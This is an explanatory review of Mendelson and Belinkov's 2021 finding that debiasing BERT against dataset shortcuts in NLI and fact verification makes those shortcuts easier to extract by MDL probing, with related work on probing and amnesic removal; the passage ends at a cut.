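# Debiasing language-understanding models and the bias left in their representations: Mendelson and Belinkov (2021)

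## Dataset shortcuts and the training methods meant to remove them

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained language models not to rely on known shortcuts in their datasets. The models mostly did better on test sets where those shortcuts fail, but a simple classifier could usually detect the shortcuts more easily in these models' internal representations than in those of ordinarily trained models.

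Mendelson and Belinkov, both at the Technion in Israel, worked with BERT, a neural network that Google pretrained on large amounts of text and released in 2018. Researchers adapt BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of that task. If a surface feature of the examples happens to predict the label without being a reason for it, the model can learn that feature instead of the task. Such a feature is called a dataset bias, or shortcut. "Bias" here does not mean prejudice against a social group. Debiasing is training meant to stop a model from relying on these shortcuts.

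### Two tasks and their shortcuts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". This pair comes from SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). To create the pairs, crowd workers read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has about 433,000 examples and covers more varied text, drawn from ten genres of written and spoken English.

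Fact verification closely resembles natural language inference, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. In an example from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the evidence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The paper's dataset, also called FEVER, contains 185,445 claims. Annotators took facts from Wikipedia, altered many of them, and then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

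People who write thousands of false sentences fall into habits, and they often negate something. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one SNLI worker wrote as a contradiction that she is not taking money for any of them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. A basic text classifier they trained on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

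FEVER has the same weakness. During trials, most annotators had trouble negating a claim except by adding "not". Thorne and colleagues redesigned the annotation interface to discourage this, but the pattern remained. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that "did not" appeared with the refuted label 83% of the time in the training claims. A BERT model that saw only the claims reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

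Word overlap, by contrast, is a cue for entailment. An easy way to write a true caption is to delete words from the old one, and Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 training examples in MNLI support the rule "if all the hypothesis words are in the premise, answer entailment", while 261 contradict it. A stricter version, the subsequence rule, applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise; 1,274 examples support it and 72 contradict it. The first rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. The stricter rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".

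### Challenge sets

Ordinary test data come from the same process as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut scores well on both. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, where a given shortcut leads to wrong or useless answers.

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, tests whether models rely on word overlap to predict entailment. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In every pair, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but the first entails the second in only half of the pairs. The four models they tested, including BERT, labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly. On the non-entailed pairs, where random guessing would get 50%, accuracy was mostly below 10%. BERT got 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

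For fact verification, Schuster and colleagues wrote FEVER-Symmetric by hand. They would take a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, along with supporting evidence, and write a second claim and supporting evidence in which he is American. Pairing each claim with the other's evidence then gives two refuted pairs. Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so its wording alone gives no information about the label. The set has 956 pairs. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER data to 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

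The "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI come from filtering instead. Gururangan and colleagues kept only the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three NLI models they tried dropped from 86.5% accuracy on the full SNLI test set to 72.7% on the hard subset. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, made a similar subset from MNLI's development data, which Mendelson and Belinkov used. Filtering gives a weaker guarantee than construction by hand. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" creates a new shortcut, because the word then points to the other two labels.

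### The bias-only model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argued against trying to remove the shortcut from the model altogether, because the task can require the same features that give a label away. A negation, for example, often does make a contradiction. They note that an earlier attempt at removal lowered accuracy on the hard part of SNLI. The methods that Mendelson and Belinkov examined change the training loss instead, and all of them need a second, weaker network, called a bias-only model, that predicts the label from the shortcut. During training, its predictions reduce the influence of examples that the shortcut already solves. At test time, the researchers set it aside and use only the main model.

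If the shortcut is known, the simplest bias-only model receives only the input needed to use it. For the negative-word shortcut, the model reads only the hypothesis, or only the claim in FEVER. For the overlap shortcut, it receives a few hand-chosen features, such as whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, whether they appear there as an unbroken sequence, and how similar the two sentences' word vectors are.

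Researchers must know about a shortcut before they can choose features for it. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tried to avoid this requirement. They added a digit that revealed the label to some MNLI examples and trained BERT on the data. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly 100% of test examples where the digit was correct and on almost none where it was misleading. A BERT model that has seen only a little data should therefore work as a shortcut detector, so they used one fine-tuned for several epochs on a small random sample. Mendelson and Belinkov used samples of 2,000 examples for MNLI, 3,000 for SNLI and 500 for FEVER.

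Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the bias-only model rather than its training data. They used TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, and fine-tuned it on the whole training set without specifying which shortcuts it should learn. On HANS it labelled 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs, as expected of a model that had learned almost nothing but word overlap. The team also sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong. It had answered "contradiction" on 46% of them, nearly always with a negative word in the hypothesis, and "entailment" on 51%, mostly with high overlap.

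Researchers also choose whether to train the bias-only model first and freeze it, as Sanh and colleagues did, or train it together with the main model, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did. Mendelson and Belinkov tried both, in most of the combinations the methods allow.

### Three debiasing objectives

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model gives each label a probability, and its loss on an example is −log p_m(y), where p_m(y) is the probability it gives the true label y. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The three objectives differ in how the loss uses p_b, the probabilities from the bias-only model.

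Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_c = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

The loss is −log p_c(y), so training optimizes the combined prediction rather than the main model's own. When the bias-only model is confident and right, the loss is small and the main model learns little from the example. When it is confident but wrong, the main model has to outweigh it to lower the loss. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, it doesn't affect the combination, and the main model trains as usual.

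Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give a probabilistic reason for the product. Split the input x into the shortcut features x_b and everything else, x_r. If these are independent of each other given the label, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_r) · p(y | x_b) / p(y)

When the labels are equally common, dividing by p(y) makes no difference. The bias-only model supplies p(y | x_b), and the main model should learn the remaining factor, p(y | x_r), a prediction from everything except the shortcut. But the independence condition can fail. Clark and colleagues tested a case in which one planted word hinted at the label and a second showed when the hint was unreliable. When it was unreliable, the main model assigned the hinted label an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would assign it 33%. The main model had overcorrected by learning to subtract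 the bias-only model's answer.

Debiased focal loss, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues introduced, leaves the main model's prediction alone and multiplies its loss by a weight:

(1 − p_b(y))^γ · (−log p_m(y))

An example counts less in training when the bias-only model does better on it. The number γ sets how steeply the weight falls. At γ = 0, every weight is 1 and training is unchanged. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2, as did Mendelson and Belinkov for most of their models. Because the weight depends only on the probability the bias-only model gives the true label, it can fail to reflect a shortcut that rules out one wrong answer without picking the right one. Clark and colleagues saw this happen with the γ = 1 version. Their bias-only model gave the true label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, the weights were nearly equal, and the method performed poorly.

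Both of these objectives discard some of what the easy examples could teach. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularization to avoid that loss. They first fine-tune a teacher, identical in design to the main model, in the ordinary way. For each training example they take the teacher's probabilities p_t and the bias-only model's probability for the true label, β = p_b(y), and flatten the teacher's answer accordingly:

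S_j = p_t,j^(1−β) / Σ_k p_t,k^(1−β)

Here j and k run over the labels. When β = 0, the teacher's distribution is unchanged, and as β approaches 1, it approaches a uniform distribution. Finally, they train the main model to reproduce the flattened probabilities instead of the original labels, which is called distillation. The main model still learns from every example, but it learns to make less confident predictions on those the shortcut solves.

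In a two-class example, suppose the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives the true label a probability of 0.95. Logarithms are natural.

| | Bias-only model gives the true label 0.9 | Bias-only model gives the true label 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Product of experts: loss | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2: weight | 0.01 | 0.81 |
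| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2: loss | 0.007 | 0.561 |
| Confidence regularization: target for the true label | 0.573 | 0.934 |

Focal loss weights the example that defeats the shortcut 81 times as heavily as the one the shortcut solves. With product of experts, the losses differ by a factor of about 22, but the gradients, which update the main model, differ by a factor of nine (0.9 against 0.1). The main model would have to give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the harder example to bring the combined prediction to 0.5. Confidence regularization is the gentlest of the three because its target favours the right answer even on the easy example.

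### The assumption under test

These methods improve models' predictions on test sets built to expose shortcuts, though some reduce accuracy on other examples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3% with product of experts and to 64.0% with focal loss. In *Mind the Trade-off*, confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. Sanh and colleagues, using product of experts with TinyBERT, raised accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%, but accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Part of the gain probably comes from the model answering "not entailed" more often.

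Researchers still use these objectives, often as baselines for new methods. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares its own technique with product of experts and confidence regularization on MNLI, FEVER and a set of paraphrase questions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) applies product of experts to a small model on SNLI, although its formula reweights examples instead of multiplying predictions.

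Mendelson and Belinkov divide the model into two stages, f(x) = F(R(x)). R turns the input into a vector, called the representation, and the classification layer F turns that vector into a label. In BERT, the representation is the vector at a special marker at the start of the input. A challenge set checks only the final label, so a model's score could rise because R no longer encodes the shortcut, or because R still encodes it but F gives it less weight. According to Mendelson and Belinkov, work on debiasing had assumed that a better score also means more robust features in R.

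Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used probes to examine the models' representations directly. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method and its limitations, defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. The model stays frozen, and the probe receives only its vector for a sentence pair. The overlap probe predicts whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, and the negation probe predicts whether the hypothesis contains a negative word. If debiasing had removed these features from the representation, they should be harder to predict from a debiased model than from a baseline, the same BERT fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

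## How Mendelson and Belinkov measured the bias and what they found

### The models and the probing tasks

Fine-tuned models that score similarly on ordinary data can differ widely on challenge sets, so Mendelson and Belinkov trained each model with five random seeds and reported means and standard deviations. The main model was always BERT-base. For comparison, they probed pretrained BERT without fine-tuning and, as a lower bound, a BERT with random weights.

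The probe was linear: it takes a weighted sum of the representation's entries and cannot build more complicated features of its own.

Mendelson and Belinkov probed for three properties: Overlap (all the hypothesis words occur in the premise), Subsequence (the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise) and NegWords (the hypothesis or claim contains a negative word). They detected NegWords by matching against a list of 27 words, including those ending in "n't", so this property does not account for double negatives or negation in the premise. They tested NegWords on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and the two overlap properties on SNLI and MNLI only, for a total of seven probing tasks.

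Examples with the property are a minority in all three datasets, so Mendelson and Belinkov kept all of them and sampled an equal number of the others. With this balance, guessing is 50% accurate and the result does not depend on how common the shortcut is. The resulting training sets range from 4,438 examples for Subsequence on SNLI to 126,232 for NegWords on MNLI.

The task label is a possible confound. A fine-tuned model's vector has to encode its answer, and overlap is correlated with entailment, so a probe could partly predict overlap from the answer. Balancing the probing set does not remove that correlation. Mendelson and Belinkov also looked at examples from one label at a time and report the same trends.

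### Why probe accuracy is not enough

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing its training examples, even when the vectors have no clear structure for it to learn. Voita and Titov showed this with ELMo, a language model older than BERT, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They trained one probe to predict parts of speech and another to predict random tags, with each word keeping its own tag wherever it appeared. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised this comparison, called a control task, in 2019. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%).

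Accuracy also depended on details of training such as the random seed. ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on parts of speech with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%).

Earlier researchers had shrunk their probes or cut their training data until the expected differences appeared. But in *mdl probes*, a blog post about the method, Voita (2020) objects that settings tuned for one task may not suit another.

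### Measuring extractability by compression

Voita and Titov instead ask how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the vectors make a property easy to learn, a probe can predict most of the labels after seeing a few, and the rest take few bits to send. They describe two ways to calculate this cost. Mendelson and Belinkov used the simpler one, online coding, which works as follows:

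1. The sender transmits the first small slice of labels without a probe. With two equally likely labels, each costs one bit.
2. Sender and receiver train identical probes on that slice.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next slice. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits: 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, one bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1.
4. Both retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and move on to the next slice, until none are left.

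Nobody has to send anything in practice. The total is the sum of the probe's losses on each new slice, plus the cost of the first slice:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1})

Here K is the number of possible labels, t_i is the number sent by the end of slice i, and p_i is the probe trained on those t_i labels. Compression is the cost of sending all n labels with no probe, divided by this total:

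C = n log₂ K / L_online

A higher value means that the property is easier to extract. On the ELMo control task, online coding needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so it ranked the two correctly, unlike accuracy.

Mendelson and Belinkov sent the first 2% of the labels without a probe and retrained the probe at 3%, 4.4%, 6.5% and so on up to 67.6%. Voita and Titov had started at 0.1%, but Mendelson and Belinkov's probing sets were smaller, and training on so little data would have been unstable.

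The Overlap set for MNLI has 18,542 training labels, which take 18,542 bits to encode without a probe. The first slice contains about 371 of them. The baseline model has a compression of 3.2, which means about 5,794 bits in total, or 0.31 per label. The debiased model with the most extractable bias has a compression of 4.9, which means about 3,784 bits, or 0.20 per label. Over the whole course of training, a probe on this model's vectors therefore makes fewer errors, or less confident ones, than a probe on the baseline's.

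The bit counts may be too low, however. On the random-weight BERT, the Overlap probe was right only 59.7% of the time, so compression should have been close to 1, but the reported value is 1.4. A mix of units could explain this. If the code length without a probe were in bits and the code length with one were in natural-logarithm units, compression would be inflated by a factor of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. If so, the two totals are really about 8,360 and 5,460 bits. All the compression values would be too high by about the same factor, so comparisons between models would still hold.

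Compression also measures how easily a probe can learn a property, which is different from how much information the vector contains. Two vectors could both determine whether a pair has overlap, even if a linear probe can learn to detect it quickly from only one. Mendelson and Belinkov sometimes write that debiased models "encode" more bias, but their results more directly support the claim that the bias is easier to extract.

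### Compression before and after debiasing

For each of the seven probing tasks, the table shows the debiased model with the highest compression. For Overlap and Subsequence, challenge-set accuracy is measured on the matching non-entailed pairs in HANS. For NegWords, it is measured on the hard subsets of MNLI and SNLI, and on FEVER-Symmetric. "Joint" means the bias-only model was trained together with the main model, and "frozen" means it was trained before it.

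| Probing task | Random weights | Pretrained | Baseline | Highest debiased model | Challenge-set accuracy: baseline → that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, MNLI | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 (focal loss, TinyBERT, joint) | 38.9% → 74.0% |
| Subsequence, MNLI | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 (focal loss, TinyBERT, joint) | 6.5% → 57.6% |
| Overlap, SNLI | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 5.8 (focal loss, overlap features, joint) | 48.4% → 69.1% |
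| Subsequence, SNLI | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.7 (focal loss, overlap features, joint) | 2.4% → 21.0% |
| NegWords, MNLI | 1.48 | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.85 (confidence regularization) | 76.7% → 76.6% |
| NegWords, SNLI | 1.47 | 2.01 | 3.48 | 5.24 (focal loss, hypothesis only, joint) | 80.5% → 82.9% |
| NegWords, FEVER | 1.37 | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.31 (focal loss, TinyBERT, frozen) | 56.0% → 62.2% |

The clearest results are for the two overlap properties on MNLI. All eight debiased models beat the baseline on HANS and have higher compression, from 3.6 to 4.9 for Overlap and from 3.9 to 4.7 for Subsequence. The gains on HANS are large but noisy. The baseline's 38.9% on the Overlap pairs has a standard deviation of 18.8 points across the five seeds.

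The model with the highest compression in each row makes the effect look larger than it typically was, but the direction is consistent. Of the 50 compression values Mendelson and Belinkov report for debiased models across all seven tasks, 46 are above the corresponding baseline.

Some of the differences are small. On FEVER, all seven debiased models are above the baseline's 2.97, but four exceed it by less than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.10. The differences are larger on NegWords for SNLI, where every debiased model reaches at least 4.41, compared with 3.48 for the baseline.

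These results also show why accuracy would have been a poor measure. On Overlap for SNLI, compression rose from 4.6 for the baseline to 5.8 for the model with the highest compression, but the probe's accuracy rose only from 93.8% to 94.6%.

The four exceptions come from two models trained on SNLI, one using confidence regularization and the other using focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT. Their compressions are 4.2 and 4.1 on Overlap, compared with 4.6 for the baseline, and 4.4 and 4.5 on Subsequence, compared with 5.4. Both models still did better than the baseline on HANS, with 62.0% and 55.7% on the Overlap pairs, compared with 48.4%. So better predictions do not always come with a more extractable shortcut, although Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that unbiased predictions imply biased representations.

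The exception for confidence regularization may depend on the setup. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) used TinyBERT as the bias-only model and reported a compression of 5.20 for the method on the same task, above a baseline of 4.39.

Ordinary fine-tuning often raises a shortcut's extractability more than debiasing does. For Overlap on SNLI, fine-tuning raised compression from 2.2 to 4.6, and the seven debiased models average only 4.8. On FEVER, fine-tuning raised it from 1.64 to 2.97, and the debiased models average 3.10. Debiasing added much more for Overlap on MNLI, where compression rose from 1.9 to 3.2 with fine-tuning and averages 4.3 after debiasing. For NegWords on SNLI, fine-tuning and debiasing each added about 1.4.

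### Whether more robust models have more extractable shortcuts

Mendelson and Belinkov also make the stronger claim that the better a method debiases predictions, the more extractable it makes the bias. To test this, they correlated compression with each debiased model's improvement over the baseline on the challenge set, separately for each probing task and with one data point per model.

They give no significance tests for these correlations. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the size a correlation would need to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, from a table of critical values published by the University of Sussex.

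| Probing task | Number of models | Correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegWords, SNLI | 6 | 0.757 | 0.811 |
| NegWords, MNLI | 7 | −0.257 | 0.754 |
| NegWords, FEVER | 7 | 0.289 | 0.754 |
| Overlap, SNLI | 7 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| Overlap, MNLI | 8 | 0.358 | 0.707 |
| Subsequence, SNLI | 7 | 0.672 | 0.754 |
| Subsequence, MNLI | 8 | 0.626 | 0.707 |

None of the seven correlations reaches the significance threshold, though Overlap on SNLI misses it by only 0.002. Four would pass a one-sided test, which has lower thresholds because it considers only a positive correlation, but two of those would pass by less than 0.005. A one-sided test requires a reason to predict a positive correlation in advance, which is hard to give when Mendelson and Belinkov call their finding counter-intuitive. The models are also not independent samples, since many share an objective or a bias-only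 model. Six of the seven correlations are positive, so the trend may be real, but six to eight models are too few to establish it.

The relationship between compression and HANS accuracy can be loose for individual models. On Overlap for MNLI, confidence regularization has the third-highest compression of the eight debiased models (4.6) but the lowest HANS accuracy (53.2%).

The negative correlation, for NegWords on MNLI, has a different explanation. Three of the seven debiased models did slightly worse than the baseline on the hard subset, yet compression rose for all seven. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that a shortcut can become more accessible without a corresponding change in the model's predictions. The result supports their broader finding that debiasing makes bias easier to extract, but not the claim that extractability rises with robustness.

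### Stronger debiasing within one method

Debiasing methods differ in more than their strength, so Mendelson and Belinkov ran another experiment in which they varied only γ, the number that controls how steeply focal loss reduces the weight of examples that can be solved with the shortcut. If the bias-only model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the example's weight falls to a tenth at γ = 1 and to a ten-thousandth at γ = 4.

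Mendelson and Belinkov trained models on MNLI with γ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Compression rose with γ for both Overlap and Subsequence. The objective and the data stayed the same, so this comparison gives better evidence than the correlations do that debiasing itself makes the shortcut more extractable.

This experiment tests only one method on one dataset, with four settings. Mendelson and Belinkov report only compression for it and don't give HANS accuracy at each setting. The result therefore links extractability to how strongly the training discourages the shortcut, not to how robust the model becomes.

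### Other linguistic information

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether debiased models have richer representations in general, which would make many properties easier to extract and could also explain the models' better performance on challenge sets. They used nine probing tasks from SentEval, a collection of tests for linguistic properties such as the tense of the main verb, the number of the subject and the depth of the parse tree. They left out a tenth task, which has 1,000 classes, because training probes for it would have taken much longer.

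Fine-tuning on MNLI generally made these properties harder to extract, although it made the shortcuts easier to extract. For tense, compression fell from 3.05 in pretrained BERT to 2.38 in the baseline. The eight debiased models averaged 2.52, so debiasing recovered only a little of the loss.

| Property | Pretrained | Baseline | Average of debiased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 3.05 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
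| Subject number | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Object number | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 2.41 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Parse-tree depth | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.56 |

The debiased average is above the baseline on all nine tasks, but usually by a small amount. For subject number the increase is about 7%, compared with about a third for Overlap on the same dataset. The average for sentence length rises more, from 1.49 to 2.24, but the baseline's standard deviation on that task is 1.2, so the comparison is not informative. Most of the increase in the shortcuts therefore cannot be explained by the representations becoming richer in general.

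Mendelson and Belinkov do not think greater extractability is necessarily bad. The NegWords probe detects only whether a negative word is present. It does not measure how the model represents the meaning of the negation, which could help the model generalize. They also suggest that the linguistic information the debiased models retain may contribute to their better performance on challenge sets.

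## Whether a bias that can be decoded still affects predictions

Higher compression in a debiased model does not prove that the shortcut still affects the model's answers, because the classification layer may not use the information that a probe can decode.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) had already demonstrated this problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained several small networks on the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose between labels. For comparison, they also trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then probed the networks for the tense of new sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing.

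Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained the same network on all of MNLI, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. They also built an artificial task in which a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although networks with smaller vectors encoded it less.

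These experiments explain how a model can contain a shortcut it does not use. They do not easily explain why debiasing made shortcuts more extractable, because Mendelson and Belinkov's baseline and debiased models started from the same pretrained BERT and were trained on the same examples.

### Testing use by removal

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a causal test: remove the property from the representation and see whether the predictions change. It works as follows:

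1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the model's vectors.
2. Erase the direction that the classifier relies on. For a single direction w of length one, this means replacing each vector h with h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat, until the classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the model's original prediction layer and measure the loss of accuracy.

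The first three steps are an existing method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Removing any directions can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

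They applied the test to BERT's prediction of words that were visible in the input. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet removing that information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, the same removal lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

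Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much removing the property hurt the model's predictions, though six properties are too few to rule one out. They warn that INLP, their removal method, removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and can also remove other features correlated with the property.

The second problem was serious. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. INLP needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations such as subject and object, although BERT's vectors have only 768 entries. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but it fell further, to 4.7%, after the same number of random projections. The drop therefore gave no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

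Two more targeted methods did give such evidence. Mean projection removes one direction for each of the 41 relations, the one between the average vector for that relation and the average for all the others. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after 41 random projections. LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about the property, lowered accuracy to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for its random control.

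Mendelson and Belinkov did not run a removal test on their debiased models, so their results do not show whether the classification layer uses the shortcut that the probe finds.

### Why debiasing could make a shortcut easier to extract

The debiasing objectives may reward the main model for detecting the shortcut. The following derivation is not from Mendelson and Belinkov's paper. Suppose that the label depends only on the content c of a sentence pair, so the shortcut adds no information about the label once c is known. Suppose also that the bias-only model is fixed and that the main model can produce any probabilities.

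Under product of experts, the expected loss is lowest when the combined prediction equals p(y | c). Since the combined prediction is proportional to p_b(y) · p_m(y), the best main model is

p_m(y) ∝ p(y | c) / p_b(y)

Under debiased focal loss, the expected loss for a given content and shortcut is −Σ_y p(y | c) (1 − p_b(y))^γ log p_m(y), which is lowest at

p_m(y) ∝ p(y | c) (1 − p_b(y))^γ

In both cases the ideal output depends on p_b, and therefore on the shortcut. The table gives the probability of entailment the main model should output when there are two labels and the content makes entailment 60% likely.

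| Bias-only model's probability of entailment | Product of experts, or focal loss with γ = 1 | Focal loss with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training would reward an output of 0.60 in every row. A debiased model has to detect the shortcut to correct for it, and with two labels the size of the correction in log-odds is proportional to γ. This would fit Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that compression rose with γ. Confidence regularization has a similar requirement, because the bias-only model's prediction determines how confident the main model should be.

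If this happens, the shortcut still affects predictions, but high overlap makes the model less likely, rather than more likely, to answer "entailment". That could raise accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS and lower it on the entailed half, as happened to the model that Sanh and colleagues trained with TinyBERT.

Clark and colleagues had already observed this kind of overcorrection in their test with two planted words. Under the independence assumption behind their justification for product of experts, the best main model can ignore the shortcut. When they broke the assumption, they could repair the damage by letting the main model scale the bias-only model's influence on each example:

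p_c = softmax(log p_m + g(x) · log p_b)

The learned weight g(x) was almost exactly zero where the hint was unreliable and about 1.9 elsewhere. The main model then gave the hinted label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the 33% an unbiased model would give.

The derivation has limits, and nobody has shown that it explains Mendelson and Belinkov's data. If the content settles the label completely, p(y | c) is 1 for one label and 0 for the others, and the correction vanishes. A model that must detect a shortcut also need not store it in a form that a linear probe can separate from everything else. In five of the seven models with the highest compression in their results, the bias-only model trained alongside the main one instead of staying fixed.

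In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) offer another explanation, based on two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would give it the first example's label. Both probabilities are low for a director's name in a film review. But the word "not" can be necessary for a contradiction without being sufficient for one, and Joshi and colleagues argue that word overlap is likewise necessary for entailment.

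To use a necessary feature correctly, a model has to combine it with its context. If a model represents the phrase "not good", a probe can detect "not" in that representation, so the model's handling of negation can improve without making negative words harder to extract.

Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. They compared word overlap in MNLI with an irrelevant feature they planted, "!!" at the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of which had the neutral label. Besides product of experts and focal loss, they tried subsampling, which discards training examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. The table shows compression.

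| Training | Word overlap | Planted "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Overlap was at least as extractable with every debiasing method as without one, which repeats the 2021 result on a different model. Subsampling made the "!!" much harder to extract, as Joshi and colleagues expected of an irrelevant feature, but the two methods that use a bias-only model hardly changed its extractability. The derivation would predict this, because those two methods reward detecting a shortcut whether or not it is relevant to the task. But subsampling also reduces the amount of training data, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference.

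They also used INLP to remove each feature from the representations of models trained on subsampled data, and trained new classifiers on the result. After about 300 rounds, when the overlap probe began to fail, accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment dropped sharply. Removing the "!!" feature had little effect. The drop suggests that NLI models need information about overlap to do the task well, although 300 rounds of INLP may have removed much other information too.

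### Retraining the classification layer

Another way to find where a debiasing method takes effect is to freeze the representation and train a new classification layer on it. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov did this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) for gender bias, which is a social bias rather than a dataset shortcut like those in NLI.

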